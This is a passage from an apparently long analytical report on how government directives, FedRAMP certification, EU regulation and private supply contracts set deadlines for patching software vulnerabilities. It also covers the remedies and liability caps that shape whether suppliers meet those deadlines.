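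That freedom could leave a hosting company with ten agency customers facing ten definitions of when the three days begin. In 2023 the government proposed a common set of minimum security terms in the Federal Register notice *Federal Acquisition Regulation*. According to FedScoop's *New rule would set governmentwide cyber standards for contracts*, the government reasoned that separate agency policies create inconsistent requirements, add costs and reduce competition.

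The contractor then has to pass the duty to its own suppliers through a flow-down clause. Each supplier's deadline has to run from the same event as the contractor's and end sooner. Suppose CISA lists a flaw at noon on Monday and the contractor has 72 hours to fix it. The contractor tells its hosting company at midnight that night, and the hosting company has 72 hours from notice. If the hosting company finishes at midnight Thursday night, it meets its own deadline, but the contractor is 12 hours late.

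The forensic check needs its own clause. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells compliance services, notes that an agency cannot look for intruders inside a provider's systems without the provider's help. A subcontractor that patches within a day but restarts the server first may meet its deadline and still destroy evidence of an intrusion.

### FedRAMP changes the rules for everyone at once

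FedRAMP avoids most of this bargaining. Federal policy steers agencies towards cloud services that FedRAMP has certified, so a provider that loses certification can lose its federal customers. FedRAMP can change the conditions of certification for more than 650 services without anyone signing a contract modification or agreeing on a price.

FedRAMP used that power six days after CISA issued the directive. It had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period to 1 January 2028. Notice 0014, published on 16 June 2026, brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Until March, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP tells every agency about the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud vendor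 Knox Systems, complained that FedRAMP had promised to make this change slowly and gently.

Between June and mid-November 2026, FedRAMP issued no notice moving the dates. On 10 November it announced that it would use its next test of providers' security inboxes to ask how much progress they had made.

### What a provider must work out about each flaw

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a provider to make several judgements about every flaw it detects:

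- **Exploitability:** Is an attacker likely to be able to use the flaw in this service, given how the provider has set it up?
- **Internet reach:** Can data sent from the internet trigger the flaw? This is wider than CISA's exposure question. A database with no internet connection counts if a website passes it text typed by strangers.
- **Impact:** How badly could exploitation hurt agencies, on a scale from N0 (almost certainly no harm) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency)?
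- **Automation:** The provider must assume that an attacker can automate the exploit unless it has evidence to the contrary.

The rule on automation sets a default for cases where CISA has published no answer, and it puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the system best. Its effect may be modest, though, because FedRAMP's table of deadlines doesn't include automation as a factor. Automation can matter only indirectly, when a provider judges whether a flaw is exploitable.

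FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets those deadlines by class of service. Class B is for systems where a breach would do limited harm, Class C for moderate harm and Class D for severe harm. These are the times for flaws that are both exploitable and reachable from the internet:

| | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to evaluate, from detection** | 7 days | 5 days | 2 days |
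| **Time to act on N5, from evaluation** | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| **Time to act on N4** | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| **Time to act on N3** | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| **Time to act on N2** | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

The repair period starts when the provider finishes its evaluation, so the evaluation and repair periods add together. A Class C provider can take seven days from detection to deal with the worst kind of flaw. In that time it must reduce the impact to a lower rating, which a partial mitigation can do, but it does not have to remove the flaw.

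FedRAMP said it had confirmed with CISA that providers who follow these rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations. That is hard to accept for every flaw, because the directive allows three days for the worst unlisted flaws on exposed machines, while FedRAMP's rules allow a Class C provider seven.

The verbs matter too, because FedRAMP uses MUST for a duty and SHOULD for something a provider may depart from for a good reason. Providers MUST detect, evaluate and report flaws, but they SHOULD meet every deadline in the table and fix KEV-listed flaws by CISA's due dates. FedRAMP can be much stricter in an emergency. On February 25, 2026, when attackers were exploiting Cisco network equipment, it told providers that they MUST install Cisco's updates by 5 p.m. on February 27.

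### Evidence, and who reads it

A provider must report to its agency customers at least once a month. For each open flaw, the report includes, among other things, when and how the provider found it, when it finished the evaluation, each impact rating it has assigned, when it expects to lower the rating next, and whether the flaw is overdue or likely to become so. If the provider has not fully mitigated or removed a flaw after 192 days, it can leave the flaw open but must label it "accepted" and explain why.

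Agencies may not review flaws very closely. FedRAMP recommends that they generally review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* also discourages them from contacting certified providers separately about CISA's directives, because FedRAMP collects the answers for everyone, which saves a lot of duplicate work.

The weakness is that the provider assigns the ratings. A Class C provider that rates an exploitable, internet-reachable flaw N2 instead of N3 gets 48 days instead of 16, and the flaw drops off the list that agencies are advised to read. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgement will count against a provider's certification, but it expects bad ratings to be discovered mainly through breaches. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reported that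 critics fear providers will race to satisfy the reporting rules without becoming more secure.

An agency can reduce this risk by asking for records that are harder to distort than a rating. InfusionPoints suggests the timestamps from detection to closure for each flaw, the reasons for each classification, the history of changes to the inventory of exposed machines, and proof that a mitigation removed the risk.

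### Losing approval

FedRAMP has begun to show that it will use revocation, though so far to enforce a simpler duty than patching. In 2025 its urgent messages failed to reach many providers because nobody maintained their inboxes, so it required every provider to keep a working security inbox and began testing these inboxes each quarter. It published a timetable of rising penalties for 2026, with public notice of failures from March, removal from its marketplace from May, and a three-month ban on relisting from July.

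FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness Unpacking the Security Inbox Results* (2026) reported an 80% response rate in a test before the grace period ended. The rate was 99% in July, in the first test with immediate consequences. FedRAMP (2026) named the ten services that did not respond, including products from Accenture Federal Services and CGI Federal. It gave them until 4 August to submit a corrective plan or lose certification the next day.

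The threat probably explains much of the improvement, but not all. FedRAMP also sent several reminders, searched its files for other contacts and asked agency customers to help. Answering an email is far easier than repairing a large service in four days. Revoking the certification of a provider that dozens of agencies depend on would also hurt those agencies, so the threat is more credible against small providers than against the biggest ones.

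### When a security claim is false

A supplier can lose a contract for breaking one of its terms, and if it lies about complying, it also risks a suit under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the proceeds, so an engineer who knows a patching report is fabricated has a strong reason to come forward.

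The Justice Department announced several security settlements in 2025:

- **Illumina** paid $9.8 million in July over gene-sequencing machines. The government alleged that Illumina had sold them to agencies with vulnerable software and had falsely claimed that the software met security standards. It argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in.
- **Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing**, which had bought the business, paid $8.4 million in May. The government alleged that Raytheon lacked required security controls on a system it used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts.
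- **Georgia Tech's research corporation** paid $875,000 in September. The allegations included a false security score that it had submitted to the Defense Department.

All three cases settled without any finding of liability, and none depended on a missed patching deadline. Cisco's $8.6 million settlement in 2019 came closer, because a whistleblower had reported flaws in its video surveillance software in 2008 and Cisco did not warn customers publicly until 2013.

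These sums are small for large companies but would be serious for a small contractor. Illumina's was about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and Raytheon's was about 0.01% of its parent company's.

The Act punishes false statements, so it gives the government no claim for the delay when a provider truthfully reports that a flaw is overdue. Honest reports can also make a later case harder. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement counts only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. It added that if the government pays in full while knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that reads about overdue flaws every month and still pays every invoice gives the provider that evidence.

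### A promise from software makers, and its withdrawal

The government tried requiring software companies to vouch for their own security practices in writing. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software and used it to enter several federal agencies. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021, and in September 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to collect an attestation from each software producer that it followed federal guidance on secure development. A standard form followed in March 2024. An agency whose supplier could not sign had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

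The signatory of the form stated that the company ran a programme for receiving reports of flaws and dealt with them in a timely fashion, following any timelines in its own policies. A maker whose policy allowed 180 days could therefore sign truthfully. The form described a process but gave buyers no date by which to expect a patch.

The Biden administration also planned to require the collection of these forms in federal procurement rules. The Trump administration dropped that plan, and many in the industry saw this as a sign of things to come, according to Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The whole requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it put compliance ahead of real investment and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the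 form. They may also add a contract term entitling them to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. For a cloud service, that list should describe the live system.

Not all of the software industry welcomed the change. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner argued for SAFECode, an industry association, that the requirement had not been especially burdensome, because vendors only had to state that they followed the practices and one statement covered the whole government. If each agency now invents its own form, vendors will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

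Lipner is convincing on the cost of many forms. But a mature vendor could sign this one without changing anything, so it probably did little to improve those vendors. It may have pushed weaker vendors to improve, but neither Vought nor Lipner measured this. The form also rested on OMB's memoranda, so another memorandum could end it overnight. A repair deadline in a signed contract would have lasted until the contract ended or both parties changed it.

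### Regulators who write terms between private firms

EU regulators have gone further and set terms that private companies must include in their contracts with each other. The clearest case is Article 30 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, with no exemption for contracts signed earlier.

Every contract for technology services must describe the service levels, specify whether the provider may subcontract, include termination rights, and require the provider to help after an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets, so that the customer can demand correction without undue delay when the provider misses one. The customer gets rights of access, inspection and audit,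 and the provider must continue the service for a transition period while the customer moves elsewhere.

Article 30 sets no deadline for patches, but a companion regulation on risk management requires financial firms to set their own and to have a procedure for escalating missed ones. Firms must also scan the systems behind their critical functions at least weekly, and check that their technology suppliers handle flaws and report the critical ones. A bank with a 60-day patch limit can therefore comply on paper, although its supervisor may ask why the limit is so long.

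DORA mostly works through the customer, which answers to its supervisor if the contract falls short. A small bank has little leverage over a large cloud provider, but it can at least say that the law requires the clause. European supervisors also oversee the most important providers directly, and designated 19 of them in November 2025.

NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Article 21 requires companies in scope to manage security in their relationships with direct suppliers, including how each supplier handles flaws. The directive encourages them to do this through contracts. A 2024 implementing regulation is firmer for cloud, data centre and managed service providers, whose supplier contracts should, where appropriate, oblige the supplier to deal with flaws that put the provider at risk. It also requires patches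 to be applied within "a reasonable time", which is open to dispute after a breach.

NIS2 reaches companies only through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 that had not finished, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify compliance for about 28,700 companies, including 6,200 micro and small ones.

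The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, the bill brings managed service providers under regulation and lets regulators designate critical suppliers, which would then owe security duties to the regulator as well as any duties in their contracts. The bill leaves more detailed supply-chain duties, which could dictate contract terms, to later regulations. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

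None of these European rules sets a three-day limit. They require customers to ask for a deadline and give them rights to check on it. The EU regulates product makers separately, in its Cyber Resilience Act.

### Are the deadlines fair to suppliers?

Wiley Rein objects that a three-day deadline is barely realistic. This objection is strongest for contractors that run old, customised systems for a single agency, because each patch to those systems needs its own tests.

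It is weaker for cloud providers, which can repair one service for all their customers at once. FedRAMP also lets providers mitigate a flaw when they cannot remove it, and group identical machines so that they handle a flaw once. Providers had notice of the rules, which FedRAMP first proposed in August 2025 and tested in an open trial from February to May 2026. But the early date was unexpected and left them less than six months to prepare.

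Small suppliers have a different complaint, about cost. Continuous scanning, automated reports and weekend staff cost almost as much for a provider with two agency customers as for one with fifty, so the smaller provider pays far more per contract. There is little evidence on the size of this burden. FedRAMP proposed that providers report what their assessments cost, but dropped the idea in February 2026 after public comments. The inbox tests provide only weak evidence, and not of a problem particular to small firms, since large contractors were among the ten that failed in July.

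FedRAMP's longer deadlines for Class B services give some relief to providers of low-risk systems, many of them presumably small. DORA lets very small financial firms agree with a provider to have an independent auditor carry out their inspections, which also spares the provider a separate visit from each customer. Uniform terms would probably help small suppliers more than longer deadlines would, because a small firm can learn one demanding rule but can't afford a lawyer for each customer's version of it.

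A contract deadline is meant to exclude some suppliers. If a supplier cannot fix or isolate an internet-facing flaw that attackers are already using, an agency has good reason to buy elsewhere. An agency that wants to keep a small supplier can pay for the extra staff when it modifies the contract. This costs less than a breach, but the money has to come out of this year's budget.

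## Writing a repair deadline into a private supply contract

A private buyer has no directive or certification scheme to rely on, so it has to write its own deadline. Many supply contracts contain a sentence like this invented one: "The supplier will promptly remediate critical vulnerabilities in line with industry standards." A supplier could leave a server vulnerable for months and still claim to have kept that promise, because the parties have not agreed who decides which flaws are critical, when the repair period starts, what counts as a repair or what the buyer gets if the work is late.

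### What vendors already promise

Negotiations often start from the vendor's published policy. Atlassian's *Security Bug Fix Policy*, which covers Jira and the company's other workplace programs, sets a number of days for each severity level. Two smaller firms that sell add-ons for those programs, Xray and Stratus Addons, publish similar targets. Converted to days, they are:

| Vendor | Count starts when | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
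|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, cloud products | Atlassian verifies the flaw | 10 | 28 | 84 | 175 |
| Atlassian, products customers run | Atlassian verifies the flaw | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Xray, products customers run | somebody reports the flaw | 28 | 42 | 56 | none given |
| Stratus Addons | somebody discovers the flaw | 14 | 21 | 35 | 42 |

Atlassian writes that critical flaws in its cloud products "must be fixed in 10 days", but it calls these figures objectives, offers no remedy for missing them and can change them at any time. Its Japanese page for the same policy, *セキュリティ バグ修正ポリシー*, gives 14 days for critical flaws and 42 for medium ones. A buyer who wants to rely on a published policy should attach a dated copy to the contract and make the objectives binding.

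The buyer should also check the wording closely. Stratus Addons sets the same minimum CVSS score, 4, for medium and low flaws, so a flaw that scores 5 has two deadlines and one that scores 3 has none.

Oracle publishes release dates instead of day counts. Under its *Security Fixing Policies*, customers who run Oracle software themselves get security fixes on the third Tuesday of January, April, July and October, with emergency patches in between for the worst flaws. On 28 May 2026 Oracle added a monthly release for critical flaws. The quarterly releases continue and still include all the earlier fixes. A critical fix that just misses one release now waits four or five weeks for the next, instead of about three months. Oracle also plans several monthly updates for its Java software in 2027, citing AI's effect on how quickly flaws are found and fixed.

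More frequent releases help only customers who can keep up. The University of Idaho's *Oracle Critical Patch Updates* describes a database update that became available in Oracle's cloud on 8 May 2026. The university planned to install it on test systems on 12 May and on the live system on 29 May, with an outage of one to three hours. Oracle had scheduled its first monthly release of critical fixes for 28 May, a day before the university planned to finish installing the previous set.

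The payment-card industry has put a patching deadline into many private contracts. Card companies and banks require merchants to follow its security standard, PCI DSS, which gives them one month from a patch's release to install it if the flaw is critical. Since version 4.0.1, the one-month limit has again applied only to critical flaws. Each firm ranks flaws by their effect on its own systems and does not have to accept anyone else's rating, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities*. A month can be too long, since in Mandiant's 2023 data, 56% of the flaws first exploited after a patch were exploited within a month of the patch's release.

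Standard cloud agreements often measure only whether the service is running. Amazon Web Services promises that servers rented across more than one site will be reachable for 99.99% of each month, which allows about four minutes of downtime. It credits customers 10% of the bill if uptime falls below that, 30% below 99% and the whole bill below 95%. The agreement has no target for fixing flaws. An uptime target can delay a repair, because restarting a system to install a patch counts as downtime unless the contract excludes emergency maintenance.

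### Which systems and which flaws

The buyer can list the systems that the deadline covers, or define them by function, such as every system that stores the buyer's data or keeps the service running. A list is easy to check but goes out of date when the supplier adds a server. A functional definition also covers servers missing from the list, but the parties may disagree about which systems fit it. The definition should decide the scope, and a list that the supplier updates every quarter can help the buyer check it.

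A repair deadline that covers only "the Software" is risky because the supplier can read that term as its own code, excluding the open-source components inside. In March 2026, attackers released a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, which stayed available for 40 minutes (Hinton, 2026, *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*). Mercor, an AI data supplier, installed it and later reported a breach. Mercor's customers had not chosen that component and may not have known it was there.

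The parties can have a severity score, the KEV catalog or a decision table like CISA's trigger the deadline, and they also have to agree who applies it. A supplier that rates its own flaws is tempted, as a FedRAMP provider is, to rate them lower to get more time. In Atlassian's cloud table, moving a flaw from critical to high adds 18 days. A public score or a KEV listing is harder to manipulate but doesn't account for how the supplier has set up its systems.

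Under the payment-card standard, firms rank the flaws they find on their internal networks themselves, but scans from outside use the public CVSS score. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, notes that a firm has three months to deal with every flaw that scores 4.0 or more in the outside scans, whatever it thinks of the risk. A supply contract can similarly start from the public rating and let the supplier lower it only in writing, with reasons, within a day or two. If the clause instead says "critical, as determined by the supplier", the supplier can avoid the deadline by giving the flaw a lower rating.

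### When the count starts and what ends it

Atlassian counts its ten days from the day it verifies a flaw, while Xray counts its four weeks from the day somebody reports one. A vendor that took more than 18 days to verify a report could therefore meet a ten-day target and still finish later than one with four weeks from the report. Counting from verification protects the vendor from false alarms, which matter more now that AI tools can produce so many reports. A buyer can agree to this but limit the delay, so that the count begins on verification or five days after the report, whichever comes first.

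The deadline for installing a patch should start when a patch exists for the version the installer uses. Oracle tries to announce a flaw only once every supported version has a fix, but it allows delays of up to two weeks for technical problems. It also makes patches for some rarely used combinations of product and operating system only when a customer asks. A customer using one of these combinations should put a standing request for patches in its support contract. Otherwise, it may not learn that it has no patch until the day the flaw becomes public.

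The word "remediate" also leaves it unclear when the supplier has met the deadline. The PCI Security Standards Council separates flaws a firm has "resolved", meaning fixed, from flaws it has "addressed", which can mean that it switched off the vulnerable service or added some other protection. A contract needs the same distinction to set one deadline for the mitigation and a later one for the patch. It should also require a new scan before the supplier closes the finding, because a progress report can list a patch as finished when it failed to install on one machine in fifty.

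### Telling the customer

A customer that knows about a flaw can disconnect the affected system or watch it more closely until a patch arrives. The contract can require the supplier to give notice when it confirms the flaw, when the patch comes out, or when it learns of an attack. Suppliers generally prefer to wait for the patch, with good reason, because early notice to thousands of customers will probably reach attackers too. On the Thursday before each patch release, Oracle publishes a summary listing the affected products and the highest severity score, which lets customers book staff without giving attackers enough detail to build an exploit.

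Once attackers are using a flaw, keeping it secret protects only the supplier. A workable clause therefore lets the supplier stay silent until the patch is ready, but requires it to warn customers within 24 hours if it has evidence of an attack and tell them how to reduce the risk. The notice should go to a named address that someone reads at weekends. If the supplier promises only to "publish advisories on its website", customers have to keep checking the site themselves.

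### Proof that the work was done

Buyers have mostly relied on asking suppliers about their security. In a 2020 survey by the ratings firm RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, 84% of risk managers used security questionnaires to assess suppliers, but only about a third believed the answers. A false written answer can support a later claim, but the buyer cannot use a questionnaire to confirm whether a particular server has a particular patch.

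Figures on repair times are better, if the buyer picks the right ones. A supplier can fix 97% of critical flaws on time, or have a good median repair time, and still leave open the flaw that attackers are using. A list of every overdue flaw, with its age and the protection in place, is short and much harder to make look good.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. When a flaw in a common component becomes public, the buyer can check whether the supplier's product contains it and, if so, ask for a repair date the same morning. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 other agencies, sets out what buyers should request. The list should cover every component at every depth, with a new list for each version, and its authors must mark any information they do not know or have withheld.

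The guidance includes no test of whether a component list is complete. TechInformed describes a 2023 study that ran six list-making tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the tools could disagree about the same project. *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels* (Pape, 2026) cites two researchers who doubt that today's tools can produce the full list CISA asks for. A contract should therefore require the supplier to correct errors in the list within a few days, and leaving a component off the list should not excuse the supplier from a repair deadline. A component list also does not show whether the supplier has installed a patch on the systems it runs.

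Security ratings firms scan a supplier from the internet without its help. The ratings are cheap, can be updated every day, and don't rely on the supplier's own answers. A 2022 study by the broker Marsh McLennan, using data from the ratings firm Bitsight, found that companies with poor patching records had more security incidents. But a rating that predicts risk across thousands of companies can still be wrong about a particular supplier.

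Black Kite, which also sells ratings, gave an unusually clear measure of the error. It scanned 18,160 AI suppliers and flagged 34.2% for at least one critical unpatched flaw, based on the version of software that each system appeared to run. Hinton reports that a vendor can add a fix without changing the version number, which such a scan would miss. For one flaw, called Rapid Reset, Black Kite went further and tested the 2,902 companies it had flagged:

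- 963 were exposed.
- 1,059 had switched off the feature that the flaw needs.
- 880 sat behind other companies' networks, and Black Kite could not check them.

Fewer than half of the companies Black Kite could check were exposed to Rapid Reset. Rapid Reset may be an extreme case because it depends on an optional feature, and Black Kite did not describe a similar test for its other findings. A buyer that automatically cut payments after a flag like this would often punish a supplier that had done nothing wrong. The contract should instead require a flagged supplier to reply within two working days with a scan result or a repair date.

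An audit right lets the buyer check the supplier's repair records. On-site inspection gives the best evidence but costs the most, and few suppliers could host one for every customer. Most buyers accept an independent auditor's report, which covers a past period and often describes procedures more than individual machines. The buyer can also keep the right to see raw scan results, on a few days' notice, for a sample of systems it chooses. If the contract instead allows one audit a year on 60 days' notice, the supplier has two months to install overdue patches before the buyer checks.

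### Exceptions

A supplier needs some room to delay a patch that would break the service. Outages in late 2026 that kept people from their work, bank accounts and flights were probably linked to companies' efforts to patch flaws, experts said in BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The time for testing has also shrunk. Companies used to give themselves seven to ten days to test a patch and roll it out in stages, Kevin Jones, the security chief of the drug company Bayer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. Vendors had told him that attackers now sometimes need only six hours and 40 minutes from a patch's release to exploit the flaw.

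A general exception for "reasonable testing" lets the supplier decide how long testing takes. Requiring the customer's consent for every delay is safer, but unworkable for a supplier with 500 customers. A compromise is to let the supplier extend a deadline once, for a fixed number of days, if a named executive approves the delay, a mitigation is in place and the customer is told the same day. The supplier should lose the extension if attackers start using the flaw.

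Sudden surges of patches need a separate rule. *Your Patch SLA Was Written for a Different World*, a post by Kier, an IT practitioner, lists several from the spring of 2026. The security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 75 flaws in one week after running AI models over its own code, about seven times its usual monthly number. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, against a monthly average of 21 in 2025. If a contract gives each critical flaw the same three days, a supplier that cannot fix all of them in time will choose the order itself, and may start with the easiest. The parties can agree in advance that the supplier will fix flaws under attack first, then other flaws on internet-facing systems, then the rest.

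### What a missed deadline costs the supplier

The usual remedy for a missed repair deadline is a service credit, but the credit is usually too small to give the vendor a financial reason to hurry. Suppose a customer pays $50,000 a month and gets a credit of 10% of one month's fee, or $5,000, when the vendor misses a deadline. If meeting the deadline would cost the vendor $30,000 in overtime and testing and save the customer $80,000 in expected loss, prompt repair would leave the two companies $50,000 better off between them. But the vendor would have to spend $30,000 to avoid losing $5,000.

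The credit would have to exceed $30,000, or 60% of the monthly fee, before the vendor saved money by repairing promptly. If the customer noticed only half of the missed deadlines, the credit would have to exceed $60,000, more than the entire monthly fee. A single credit also gives the vendor no further reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline, because it owes the same amount whether it finishes one day late or 40.

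Liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance for a particular breach, can match the loss more closely. If the $80,000 builds up evenly over a 20-day delay, the right amount is $4,000 a day. The vendor then repairs on time whenever that costs less than the harm it prevents, and a vendor that is already late still saves money by finishing sooner. A much higher sum would make the vendor spend too much on small risks and raise its price to cover them, and it might also be unenforceable. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss, and English courts ask whether it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. The customer should therefore keep its estimate of the loss on file.

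Under a performance fee, the customer holds back part of the price and pays it only if the vendor meets its deadlines, instead of claiming a credit when the vendor misses one. Vendors may accept this more easily because it looks like a bonus, but its effect depends on how the parties divide the money. On a yearly fee of $600,000, a 10% hold-back puts $60,000 at risk. If that is a single payment, the vendor loses all of it at the first missed deadline and has no further incentive from it that year. Splitting it into quarterly payments renews the incentive every three months but puts only $15,000 at risk each time.

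Termination is the largest threat a customer can make but the least believable, because moving its data may take months of work. If the vendor expects $150,000 in future profit from the customer and thinks there is a 10% chance that the customer would leave over one late repair, the vendor's expected loss is $15,000.

| Remedy in the example | Vendor's cost if it misses the deadline | Is a $30,000 prompt repair worth it to the vendor? |
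|---|---|---|
| Credit of 10% of a month's fee | $5,000 | No |
| Liquidated damages of $4,000 a day, 20 days late | $80,000 | Yes |
| Yearly hold-back of 10%, lost at the first miss | $60,000 | Yes, but only once a year |
| The same hold-back, split by quarter | $15,000 | No |
| Right to terminate, 10% chance of use | $15,000 | No |

The remedies can be combined. A right to leave is a more believable threat if it applies after, say, three missed deadlines in a year instead of one, especially if the vendor must help with the move. The customer should refuse any clause that makes service credits its only remedy, because the vendor could then miss each deadline and owe only $5,000. A liability cap may further reduce what the vendor owes.

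### Old versions and the supplier's own suppliers

A repair deadline does little good for a version the maker no longer supports. Oracle makes no fixes for such versions and warns that they probably contain the flaws it fixes in newer ones. Atlassian supports each release for two years, and it usually patches critical flaws only in recent releases and those it has marked for long-term support. It will end support for the products that customers run themselves on 28 March 2029. A company that signed a five-year agreement for one of these products in 2026 would go without patches for about the last two years, possibly while the contract still required prompt repair.

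The buyer can ask the vendor to support the version the buyer uses for the whole contract term, which is convenient but expensive, or agree to upgrade regularly, which is cheaper but means testing each new version. Either way, the contract needs to state when support ends. It can also require 12 months' notice before that date and, if the date falls within the term, let the buyer leave without a fee or keep buying security fixes at a set price. A promise of support "in accordance with the vendor's then-current policy" lets the vendor end support early by changing its policy.

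The supplier's own suppliers cause a similar gap. The buyer can use a flow-down clause to require each of them to accept the same deadline, or it can hold the supplier responsible for meeting the deadline no matter whose component failed. Atlassian uses the flow-down method with outside developers who sell apps in its marketplace, requiring them to fix flaws by dates that depend on severity and on who runs the app. It can do this because it controls the marketplace. A buyer two steps away from a subcontractor lacks that control, so holding the supplier responsible suits it better. This approach also covers open-source components, whose authors have signed no contract. If the contract only requires subcontractors to maintain "comparable security", nobody further down the chain has a deadline.

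### Who can get these terms

JPMorgan Chase should be able to get almost any term it wants, but its April 2025 letter to suppliers set no repair deadline. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, the bank's chief information security officer, Opet (2025), told software companies to give security at least as much priority as new products. Opet asked for continuous evidence that controls work, in place of annual compliance checks, and wrote that the bank had cut off some suppliers after breaches over the previous three years. The letter caused a stir at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, and well beyond it, according to *Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025).

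JPMorganChase changed its standard supplier terms that December. Its *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) had required suppliers to fix critical flaws "within a well-defined timeframe commensurate with the vulnerability risk". *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) drops that sentence, according to its change log. Suppliers must now classify flaws by CVSS, keep a component list for all their software, and track figures such as repair times and the percentage of critical flaws fixed "within SLA". The new terms require stronger evidence, but they set no number of days, so a supplier can measure itself against whatever deadline it has chosen.

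This may be because the same terms go to a great variety of suppliers, and the bank has long described them as general minimums that a supplier can meet in different ways. Individual contracts, which are private, may contain deadlines. But in JPMorganChase's *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), a list of recommendations for other companies, the bank's technology leaders advised setting repair deadlines by severity and exposure for a company's own systems. For suppliers, they advised asking about patching, writing contracts that cover security notices, audit rights and recovery times, and then checking that suppliers comply, but they did not list a repair deadline among the contract terms. In November, they wrote in JPMorganChase's *200 days into the frontier* (2026) that attackers' tools were advancing at "warp speed" while repair was not, and that leaders should make suppliers accountable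 too.

Most buyers do much less. A BlueVoyant survey reported by CeFPro Connect found that nearly two-thirds of UK businesses do not make suppliers' cyber risk a priority. BlueVoyant sells supplier monitoring, but the UK government's figures are, if anything, worse. In its 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 14% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 7% had looked further down the supply chain. A repair clause does little for a buyer that never checks whether the supplier has met it.

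A small buyer has to accept most of a large vendor's terms, but it can compare published policies before it chooses. It may get better terms from a smaller vendor, for whom one customer matters more. American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking, No. 5, Lori Beer, JPMorganChase* reports that JPMorgan also works with smaller vendors, though its reason is to depend less on a few large ones. But many small vendors will struggle to provide weekend staff. In Black Kite's scan, nearly half of the AI suppliers with a known headcount had ten employees or fewer.

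Small buyers can also act together, for instance through a trade association that drafts a common clause. One repair to a shared cloud service protects every customer. If seven customers in the earlier example each claimed the same $5,000 credit, the vendor would owe $35,000 for missing a deadline that would have cost $30,000 to meet.

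## Liability caps and disclaimers, and how courts treat them

A late repair can cost a customer far more than any service credit, but most software contracts prevent it from recovering the difference. A few standard clauses do this:

- **Warranty disclaimer:** The vendor supplies the software "as is", without promising that it works properly or is secure.
- **Exclusion of consequential loss:** The customer can't recover knock-on losses, such as sales it misses while its systems are down.
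- **Liability cap:** The vendor owes no more than a fixed total, often the fees the customer paid over the past year.

Suppose a customer that pays its vendor $600,000 a year suffers a $4 million breach through a flaw the vendor left open. Investigating the breach, notifying people and restoring systems cost $1 million, and the other $3 million is lost sales. The contract's exclusion of lost sales leaves $1 million to recover, and a cap of one year's fees cuts that to $600,000. The customer bears the other $3.4 million, or 85% of the loss.

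Real terms can be harsher. Blackbaud, which hosts donor records for charities and universities, capped its liability to each customer at the greater of $25,000 or six months' fees and excluded consequential damages. *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (Miller, 2025), a Delaware trial court opinion, quotes both clauses.

### What American law allows

Nearly every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. Courts have often applied it to packaged software. For cloud services they rely more on general contract law, which usually gives similar results in disputes between businesses.

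Under the code, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary use. The seller can remove that promise with the words "as is", or with a conspicuous disclaimer that mentions "merchantability". The parties may also cap damages and exclude consequential loss, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court will not enforce it. Courts presume an exclusion is unconscionable if consumer goods injure someone, but not if a business loses money, so business customers seldom win on this ground.

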